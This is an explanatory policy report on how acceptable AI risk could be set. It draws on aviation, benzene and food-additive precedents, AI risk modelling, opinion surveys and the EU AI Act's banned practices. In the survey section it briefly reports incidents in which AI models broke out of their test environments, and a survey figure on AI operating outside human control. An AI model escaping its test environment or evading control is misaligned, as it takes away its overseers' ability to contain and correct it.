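Aviation regulators based their limit on the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally among them. The well-known limit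 of one in a billion flight hours therefore applies to each type of failure, and the limit for all of them together is a hundred times looser.

A manufacturer can't test for this directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Instead, it relies on known failure rates and duplicated parts. If three independent computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But a shared flaw could disable all three at once. Regulators therefore also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

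The calculation also depends on recognising which failures are catastrophic. Boeing rated the unintended activation of a flight-control function on its 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. A single faulty sensor could trigger the function, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

Aviation regulators require a more rigorous development process for software whose errors would have more serious consequences. For the most critical software, the manufacturer must trace every requirement through to the code and its tests. Regulators don't ask for a failure probability for software, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate one. An AI company that promised "aviation-level safety" would therefore be promising a rigorous development process as well as a low probability of failure.

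### Benzene and the Delaney Clause

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a cancer-causing chemical was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve. The oil industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four.

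In the lead opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens concluded that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk. "Safe" did not mean free of all risk. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant. But a reasonable person might well object to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour. OSHA had to use its own judgement for risks between those two, which differ by a factor of a million. It didn't need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable evidence supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that workers would remain exposed whenever scientists couldn't yet measure the danger.

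OSHA reviewed the evidence again, including leukaemia deaths among workers at rubber factories. It estimated that a working lifetime of exposure to benzene at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. In 1987, nine years after first issuing the limit of 1 part per million, it reissued the same limit. An AI regulator under a similar duty might take longer, because it would have no equivalent of the factory records.

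Congress had taken the opposite approach to food in 1958. The Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, prohibits regulators from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, regardless of the dose or the benefits. Congress later passed similar clauses for colourings and animal drugs.

The ban was easier to apply when laboratories could find only fairly large traces of a chemical. Once they could detect parts per billion or less, they found carcinogens in more products, often at doses that posed almost no danger. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused tumours in rats, but Congress stopped it after a public outcry. In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes with estimated lifetime cancer risks of 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion, but a federal appeals court ruled that the colouring clause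 allowed no exception for trivial risks.

Another court applied the same reasoning in 1992 to pesticide residues in processed food. Congress responded in 1996 by removing pesticide residues from the clause and requiring a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead. The rest of the ban remains in force. In January 2025 the FDA cited the ban when it withdrew approval for the colouring Red No. 3, although the agency said the dye causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that doesn't occur in humans.

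Poor evidence hurts workers under the benzene decision, but manufacturers and their customers under the Delaney Clause. The clause also became stricter over time without a vote in Congress, because better instruments brought more products under it. A law banning any AI model with a detectable ability to deceive could become stricter in the same way, since more sensitive tests would catch more models, including harmless ones.

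### How far the comparison with AI holds

The older industries' most obvious advantage is data. An aircraft manufacturer knows how often its pumps and sensors fail, and OSHA could count deaths. AI has no comparable record. Nuclear regulators also had few accidents to study when they set their limits, but they had failure rates for valves and pumps. Where they couldn't calculate a factor's effect, they could at least estimate an upper bound. HSE concluded that good design could keep human error and similar factors from raising the chance of a large release by as much as ten times. Any such bound would be hard to defend for an AI model today.

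A reactor also does one job in one place, while customers can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways somebody could misuse their systems. Existing AI risk standards offer limited help because they were written mainly for narrower systems.

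AI developers also can't list the ways a model might fail as confidently as nuclear engineers can for a reactor. Engineers choose a reactor's parts and know what each one does, so they can trace how a stuck valve might lead to a meltdown. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers and have no comparable blueprint.

The comparison is also weak because the NRC's safety goals and the one-in-a-billion rule for aircraft both exclude sabotage. Governments handle deliberate attacks on reactors and aircraft through security requirements, without setting an acceptable probability. Many of the most serious scenarios for AI involve deliberate misuse, so these numerical limits are not a direct precedent for the threshold proposed for Larch.

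The older industries still offer a precedent for who sets acceptable risk. Officials in Britain and the United States published a level they considered acceptable, gave reasons for it and let the public object, even though their risk estimates were uncertain.

### Modelling the risks of AI

Researchers are trying to produce the missing estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a risk model needs both a complete scenario and an estimate of its likelihood and severity. It adapts methods from older industries, such as the fault tree, which starts with the harm and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Where data are missing, experts estimate a range for the probability of each step. A computer can then run the scenario thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges, which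 shows how uncertain the final figure is.

Touzet and colleagues warn that published attempts tend to overlook how one step affects another. Suppose Larch's refusals fail against 10% of attackers and its account monitoring misses 10%. If the two safeguards are independent, 1% of attackers get past both. But the trick that defeats the refusals might also hide the attack from the monitoring, which then misses half of the attackers who use it. In that case 5% get past both, and the risk is five times as high, even though each safeguard still fails against 10% of attackers when measured alone.

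In late 2025 Touzet and colleagues judged the field to be "still in its infancy". Public scenarios usually covered one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and did not trace the full path to harm. Most published estimates measured only what a model could do, which is one input to a risk calculation.

Estimation of AI risk has probably advanced furthest in cybersecurity. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI published nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how much AI would help, using expert judgement and AI systems' scores on hacking tests. Critics can therefore see and dispute the assumptions behind a particular step. But much of the result still depends on expert opinion, and testing the estimates will require a record of real attacks.

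Better estimates may not be enough. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain events, such as aviation's rule on single failures. They want AI regulators to do the same. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. For the worst outcomes, developers would also have to prove that parts of their systems could not fail in specified ways. Nobody can yet give such a proof for a large AI model, so they call for work on designs that would make one possible.

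## Surveys: how much AI risk people say they would accept

Regulators in older industries mostly worked out how much risk was acceptable from the risks people already faced. For AI, several groups of researchers have asked people directly, surveying the Australian public, US national security professionals and AI experts. The experts surveyed agree more about who shouldn't set the limit than about what it should be.

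### Australians and the aviation standard

In 2025, University of Queensland researchers surveyed 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The survey's technical report is dated 26 November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026).

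Eighty percent of respondents also said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. In the question, the delay was certain to work, which cannot be guaranteed for any real policy. A majority still supported a delay of 50 years, even though many respondents would not live to see the benefits. They may care a great deal about later generations, or the length of the delay may have made little difference to their answers.

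About half of respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. That is very strict compared with what self-interest alone could justify. For someone who expects to live another 40 years and cares only about their own lifespan, 20 extra years would be worth any risk of death below one in three. The people who refused may have been thinking of everyone else, doubted the benefits, or objected to bargaining over a catastrophe at all. These reasons imply different limits on acceptable risk, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which reason a person had.

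Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When forced to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Noetel uses these results to argue for AI-specific laws and against the Australian Productivity Commission's view that they should be a last resort.

### The 4,000-fold gap

Noetel also claims that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, based on expert forecasters' estimates. The figure for flying is a 1 in 30 million chance of death per flight, and the figure for AI is a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. These are in different units, and the common unit that best fits the claim is expected deaths worldwide per year.

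Airlines carry roughly 4.5 billion passengers a year, so a 1 in 30 million risk of dying for each passenger gives 150 deaths a year, the figure in Noetel's article.

The article doesn't show its calculation for AI, but its percentages match those from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters with strong track records put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, including a 0.38% chance of human extinction. AI specialists put these chances at 12% and 3%. The table assumes a catastrophe short of extinction would kill a tenth of the world's 8 billion people.

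| Step | Skilled forecasters | AI specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a catastrophe short of extinction | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths from it (800 million × chance) | 14 million | 72 million |
| Chance of extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths from it (8 billion × chance) | 30 million | 240 million |
| Total expected deaths over 75 years | 44 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
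| Multiple of aviation's 150 | About 4,000 | About 28,000 |

Noetel rounds the second multiple to 30,000. The first multiple also fits the article's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, because 590,000 deaths a year is about 1,600 a day, or 320 per plane.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares a count of actual deaths with a forecast average. Although Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, the forecasts cover the whole period to 2100, and the danger could be much lower this year than in 2050. About two-thirds of the expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance of extinction, an estimate that is very hard to check. Without it, if every catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the gap would be about 1,500-fold.

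The choice of flying as the benchmark matters even more. Among 8 billion people, 590,000 deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 13,500 per person. Roughly 1 in 20,000 Australian residents die on the roads each year. By the same forecast, AI is 4,000 times as dangerous as flying but only one and a half times as dangerous as Australian traffic. That risk is also just under the 1 in 10,000 limit that Britain's HSE sets for a member of the public near a large industrial plant, though the AI specialists' forecast is about five times the limit. But HSE didn't write that limit for a single disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

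Meeting the aviation standard in this sense would be extremely hard. At 150 expected deaths a year, the total would reach 11,250 by 2100. If extinction were the only danger, the chance of it by then could be no more than about 1 in 700,000. Few respondents can have meant that. If the half who didn't reject the 1% risk would have accepted it, at least 44% of the sample wanted aviation's standard but would also have accepted a risk hundreds of times higher in exchange for large benefits. They may have pictured only a reliable product when they read the aviation question. Airlines' safety record is also not the same as the legal limit, which is one in a billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure.

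### American security professionals

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people who work on national security, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. In the think tank's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, said this group had been very hard to reach before.

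The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 10 million people. 40% of respondents put that chance at 5% or more. Respondents also stated the highest chance they would accept, which the report describes as the risk they would run to keep the United States ahead in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. People who care less about American leadership might set a lower limit.

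The 61% includes anyone whose two answers were equal, so it doesn't show that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make that claim at one point. It also doesn't show that respondents share a limit, because it counts both someone who would accept 0.1% and expects 1% and someone who would accept 10% and expects 20%. Those two people would disagree about whether to allow almost any release. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the respondents as deeply split on how much risk is acceptable.

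The sample probably leans towards concern about AI. The researchers recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, and 85% of respondents dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. But the survey closed before the public learned of the summer's incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments. Tkeshelashvili is sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

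### Who should set the limit

The fullest evidence on who should decide comes from the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford. In September and October 2024, they asked 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). Of those invited, 166 experts took part, and about 127 answered the questions below.

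| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The lowest-scoring statement in the survey was about leaving thresholds to companies alone, which is roughly how the most capable models are governed now. It probably scored low because respondents agreed very strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. They also thought that companies might play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44).

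The panel that respondents preferred is less definite than its score makes it look. It could stop a release only if a law gave it that power, and the statement didn't specify who would decide if the panel's members disagreed. Respondents wanted input from the general public (0.66), but less than from academics (1.43) or the companies (1.12). Some doubted that the public knew enough about the technology to contribute much.

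The experts supported limits similar in form to Britain's three bands: a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a level below which it needs no further reduction (0.91), and a duty in between to take precautions unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). But their average score was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they didn't trust current risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues take much the same view.

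The researchers didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and a few participants objected that the fixed statements didn't let people reject the premise. Respondents from companies, about a fifth of those who gave their sector, were less supportive of outside involvement. They gave an average score of 0.5 to telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 from everyone else.

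In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether 27 measures for developers would reduce risk. One measure was a limit on risk or capability, set by a regulator, standards body or other third party, that would halt development and deployment as soon as a model crossed it. Depending on the type of harm, between 51% and 78% agreed that this would reduce the risk. Agreement was higher for incident reporting (70% to 91%) and independent audits before release (62% to 87%).

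These percentages show how many experts agreed that a measure would reduce risk, not how many supported adopting it. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to imagine that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. They didn't ask respondents to weigh the drawbacks. Someone could agree that an automatic halt would reduce risk and still oppose it, because it would delay useful models or because no competent regulator exists. The result is mainly evidence against the claim that outside limits wouldn't work even if enforced well, since most of these experts thought they would.

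*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Noetel helped to lead, is the largest of the expert studies. The study's panel of 272 experts answered questions in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises the results. The panel considered general-purpose AI developers and "governance actors", such as governments, regulators and standards bodies, the most responsible for addressing AI's risks, and users and the public the most vulnerable.

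The experts' answers reflect the same externality problem. They don't settle who should set the limit, because the researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of duty, ability to act and contribution to the harm. A developer can score highly because it causes the danger, and that is not a good reason to let it decide how much danger is acceptable. One panellist thought governance actors had more responsibility than companies, because protecting the public ultimately falls to them.

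If companies and governments carried on as before, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk. Even with cost-effective precautions, the estimates for all 24 stayed above 5%. MIT argues that a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable under most established approaches to risk. That chance is about 2% a year, a hundred times the frequency at which HSE considers an accident that kills 50 people intolerable.

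But these catastrophes could be much smaller than the ones in the other surveys. Any of three outcomes would count: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage (which a single hurricane can cause), or the collapse of democratic norms. The estimates also look odd when combined. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the experts needn't have believed the chance was that high, but they may not have checked whether their answers were consistent.

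### What stated tolerance can show

Many of these results depend on the wording. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that Australians most often preferred a "balanced" approach that keeps people safe and allows innovation. When the researchers removed that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones. The University of Queensland team's 74% also came from a forced choice, so some respondents might have picked a middle option if they'd had one. Both surveys show which way Australians lean, but not how strict a rule they would support.

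Australians' answers about the size of the risk also depend on the question. In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 75% said no. Taken literally, that means there is no risk at all, a stronger claim than most experts make. Many respondents probably meant that the risk was too small or distant to worry about. Someone who thinks so could easily demand aviation-level safety in another survey, because the demand would seem to have no downside.

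Survey answers are especially unreliable when the questions involve very small or very large numbers. In a 1993 study, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people would pay only slightly more to save a hundred times as many birds, they may not distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk either. Researchers can test for this by asking different groups about different levels of risk. If almost as many people refuse a 0.01% risk of catastrophe as refuse a 1% risk, they are objecting to catastrophe at any probability, and their refusal of the 1% risk doesn't show that 1% is their limit.

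Professionals also misreport survey results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release misstated this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen.

People who worry about AI are more likely to spend 40 minutes answering questions about it, so surveys of experts tend to overrepresent them. Only six industry experts completed the survey by Uuk and colleagues, about one in nine of those approached, compared with one in four of all experts approached. Their answers can't represent the views of AI companies. Such surveys are better for finding out whether an idea has informed support than for estimating how common that support is.

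Another objection to surveys is that people accept risks in practice that they reject when asked. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, including driving, smoking and nuclear power. Respondents generally judged the existing risks too high, though society was living with them. On this view, a regulator should base limits on what people do. The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* were neutral about this approach (−0.02), and slightly preferred using expert opinion, limits from other industries or cost-benefit analysis.

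People's behaviour is a poor guide to how much risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept. A driver can reduce the risk of a crash by taking the train, but someone who stops using chatbots is just as exposed to a pathogen that a chatbot helped to design. Using AI therefore shows that people find it useful, not that they accept its gravest risks. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people tolerate roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them. Later researchers disputed the figure, but if the pattern is even partly right, people could reasonably want a much stricter standard for AI than for driving. Surveys are one of the few ways to find out whether they do.

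Questions about what AI should never do avoid some of these problems, because respondents don't have to estimate a probability. The American security professionals disagreed about acceptable risk, but 96% agreed that only a human should decide to use nuclear weapons. Seventy percent supported a ban on autonomous military action, and 56% supported a ban on lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions to forbid, whatever the odds, may be more urgent than deciding how much risk to accept. The least popular ban, on AI in mass surveillance, had 52% support, but respondents could support it without agreeing on how many people a camera network has to watch for the surveillance to count as "mass".

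## The European Union's list of banned AI practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act originally banned eight AI practices, and an amendment in 2026 added two more. The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and, as the legal publisher Mondaq notes, also cover systems that were already on the market. Authorities have been able to fine offenders since August 2025. The two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

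*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act has no heavier penalty. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

### Who has to obey

A provider, usually the company that developed a system, may not put it on the EU market or into service if it falls under one of the bans. A deployer, an organisation that uses the system, may not use it in a banned way. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the bans cover free products and online services as well as purchased software, including products from companies outside the EU. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot for a banned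 practice breaks the law even if the chatbot's terms of service forbid that use.

The Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, to purely personal use, or to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the guidelines don't cover the two new bans.

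### Manipulation, exploitation and social scoring

Violations of the ban on harmful manipulation are the hardest to prove. An authority has to show that a system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and that these seriously impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision or were meant to. It must also show that the technique led people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that this decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. It doesn't have to show that the provider intended the result. Ordinary persuasion is lawful. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* gives the example of "dark patterns", design tricks that push users into large financial commitments.

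A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The authority has to show that the system exploited the vulnerability, distorted the person's behaviour and caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to, but it doesn't have to prove deception. A chatbot that targeted people deep in debt and steered them towards ruinous loans would probably break this ban.

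Social scoring means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personality. Article 5 bans it if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban applies to companies as well as public bodies. It would apply to the hypothetical city that moved politically disloyal residents down the housing queue, because political views have nothing to do with housing. The name of the score wouldn't matter, since the ban depends on how the city uses it. According to Mondaq, a shop can still offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods, provided the scheme is fair and everyone else keeps the standard service.

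### Faces, voices and bodies

Nobody may use AI to build or expand a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Authorities don't have to show that anyone was harmed. The ban has no written exceptions, but its wording is narrow. The law firm Wiggin notes that it doesn't cover scraping voice samples or collecting faces to train a model that doesn't identify anyone.

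Another ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as facial features, to infer a person's race, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Age isn't on that list, so the ban doesn't cover software that estimates a customer's age from a photograph. The ban exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, including by the police. A developer can therefore sort its training photographs by skin colour to check that it has enough of each.

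Article 5 also forbids inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Crime prediction and live face recognition

Police may not use AI to predict that a particular person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban can also apply to private companies in some circumstances. AI may support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban does not cover predictions about places, such as which streets are likely to have burglaries.

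The last of the original bans concerns live face recognition and similar remote identification in public places for law enforcement. It applies only to the use of such systems, so a company may still sell them. Police may use one when it is strictly necessary to:

- find specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
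- locate or identify someone suspected of a listed serious crime.

For any of these, the country must first have passed a law allowing it. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

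### The two bans added in 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act. The proposal contained no new bans, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Then Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated thousands of sexual images of real people at users' request. In March 2026 the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a ban to its negotiating position.

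In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Finland warned that adding new prohibited practices could delay the legislation and make the rules less predictable. Parliament nevertheless adopted the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026).

The resulting law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), added points (ba) and (bb) to Article 5. Point (ba) covers AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material and makes no exception for consent.

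A provider can break either ban by offering a system intended to produce the material, such as a "nudification" app. It can also do so by offering a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system with the aim of making the material, so an advertising agency that generated such an image by accident would not be liable.

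Point (ba) doesn't cover cartoons, unidentifiable nude figures, or edits that don't make an existing image more revealing or change the sexual activity it shows. Medical uses can be lawful even when the patient can't consent, for example in an emergency. Point (bb) exempts uses that national law permits, such as police investigations and tests of a model's safeguards.

A teenager who uses a nudification app at home may be exempt as a private user unless national law makes creating the image a crime. Under the Commission's guidelines, criminal activity doesn't count as purely personal. The app's provider would be breaking the ban either way.

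Unlike the other bans on the list, the rule for general image generators depends on safeguards. Suppose Larch's developer adds an image editor, and users ask it to undress a photographed person 100,000 times a day. A filter that stopped 99.9% of these requests would still let 100 through each day. The law's preamble describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the outcome or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Parliament and the Council gave no figure for "sufficiently", so regulators will have to decide how much residual risk is acceptable, just as they would for a system that the Act allows.

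### How legislators chose the list

The Act classes banned practices as "unacceptable risk". According to the Commission's guidelines, the original eight "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and Union values". The ban on crime prediction, for example, protects the presumption of innocence, and the limits on live face recognition protect privacy and the freedom to attend a protest. Nobody calculated a probability of harm and compared it with a threshold. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on Article 5, calls this approach top-down because the legislators assessed the risk themselves.

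For most practices on the list, an authority has to show only that the practice took place. Only the bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerable people require it to show actual or likely harm, and the rule for general image generators requires it to show that safeguards were inadequate.

Evidence and bargaining also shaped the list. The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, didn't ban emotion recognition, but in June 2023 Parliament voted to ban it in workplaces, education, policing and border control. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for a ban: such systems are unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and employers and schools have power over the people they would be judging.

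The final text bans emotion recognition only in work and education, because national governments resisted limits on their police and border forces. The stated reasons for the ban don't explain this limit, because an asylum seeker questioned by a border guard has even less power than an employee, and the software is no more accurate at a border than in an office.

### A worked example: emotions in a call centre

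Suppose a call centre in Lisbon buys software that analyses its workers' voices and alerts a manager when one sounds angry. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, lists almost exactly this case as a breach, because the software infers emotion from voices in a workplace for a purpose that is neither medical nor safety-related. The call centre, as the deployer, breaks the ban by using the software. The supplier breaks it too if it sold the software for this purpose. Neither could defend itself by proving that the software was accurate or that the workers didn't mind.

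Changing one fact at a time shows where the ban stops.

| What changes | Does the ban still apply? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Yes | All the elements are present |
| It analyses job applicants instead | Yes | "Workplace" includes recruitment |
| It analyses customers instead | No | Customers are not at work |
| It analyses the words of workers' written messages | No | Written words are not biometric data |
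| It analyses how workers type | Yes | Typing patterns are biometric data |
| It detects tiredness instead of anger | No | Tiredness is a physical state, not an emotion |
| It forms part of a worker's medical treatment | No | The medical exception applies |
| It warns of a danger to someone's life or health | No | The safety exception applies |
| It looks for signs of burnout across the staff | Yes | The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly |

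The easiest way for a call centre to avoid the ban is to track its customers' emotions instead of its workers'. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* explains that the call centre may track customers' anger only if it doesn't track employees' emotions at the same time. Because a call includes both voices, the software would have to separate them. Even then, the ban wouldn't prevent a manager from ranking workers by how angry their customers sounded, which would put the workers under much the same pressure.

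The difference between text and voice comes from Article 3 of the Act. As the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) points out, Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, which includes the way a person types. The ban itself mentions only systems that "infer emotions". The Commission reads the two provisions together, and another law firm, CMS, lists inferring emotions from written text as an example of what falls outside the ban. A court could instead read the ban literally and apply it to text as well. For a worker, it may make little difference whether an employer detects anger in a voice or in a chat message.

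The exceptions for medical and safety purposes are narrow. The Commission takes safety to mean protecting life and health, so a shop couldn't use the exception to catch staff who steal. Calling the Lisbon software a "wellness tool" wouldn't exempt an employer from the ban, because general monitoring of stress doesn't count as medical.

The Commission's guidelines also allow one use of emotion recognition software that Article 5 doesn't mention. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that a call centre may use it for a worker's personal training if the results aren't shared with human resources staff and can't affect the worker's assessment or promotion. This is probably sensible, but a company that relied on it would be trusting guidelines that a court could overrule.

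Software that escapes the ban must still comply with other rules. The call centre must tell customers that it is analysing their emotions, and data protection law applies. The Act also classes voice-based emotion recognition as high-risk, so the supplier will have to manage and document its risks. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the 2026 amendments postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027. Until then, the Act treats two very similar products very differently, an example of the cliff effects Kaminski warns about. Analysing emotion in a worker's voice can bring the Act's highest fine, while analysing it in a customer's voice requires little more than a notice.

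### Vague wording

The AI Act sets no numerical threshold for "significant harm" or "reasonably likely". The Commission's guidelines suggest considering how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, and how vulnerable the victims are. These factors help with extreme cases, such as distinguishing a chatbot that drives someone to suicide from one that sells somebody an unwanted €5 subscription, which isn't significant harm.

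The case is less clear if the chatbot sells that subscription to a million people, who each lose very little but together lose €5 million. The Act counts harm to a "group of persons", so an authority could argue that the total matters. The company could reply that no individual was significantly harmed. A numerical threshold would settle the argument, but companies could then design their products to stay just below it. Consumer protection law may cover manipulation that causes less than significant harm.

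The word "solely" creates a similar problem in the ban on crime prediction. A police force might add a few verifiable facts to a score that still depends mainly on a person's background. The Act doesn't specify how much those facts must contribute.

Vague bans may lead cautious companies to drop lawful products and bold ones to sell unlawful products. Court rulings would reduce the uncertainty, but they require authorities to bring cases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the bans began, no authority had announced any action under them.

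### Policing and national security

Critics of Article 5 object most to what it lets governments do. Police may run face recognition on recorded footage, because the ban covers only live identification. They may also use emotion recognition on suspects. The Act regulates both uses as high-risk.

In December 2022, Amnesty International (2022) published an open letter asking for bans on several uses of AI in migration, including systems that predict people's movements so that authorities can stop them from crossing a border. Amnesty argued that technical fixes and procedural safeguards could never make such systems acceptable. The final Act didn't include those bans.

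The exclusion for national security is broader still, and depends on the system's purpose, not on who uses it. According to the Commission's guidelines, a private company working for an intelligence agency may use live face recognition to gather intelligence without any of the conditions that apply to police. If the police used the same system to look for robbers, the Act would apply. Outsiders would struggle to check what a camera was being used for on a given day.

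This is partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to each country, so the legislators couldn't have banned national security uses. They had more freedom over policing, though Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from some of the policing rules. The formal conditions for live face recognition are demanding, since police need a national law, a rights assessment and independent approval. But the threat of a fine may be weaker for police than for companies, because each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

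*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, raises the separate objection that European companies may still export systems that the EU bans at home. The bans cover the EU market and use within the EU, so a firm in Paris could sell a social scoring system to a government outside the EU. If such a system inherently violates human dignity, it does so wherever the victims live.

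### No ban on catastrophic risk
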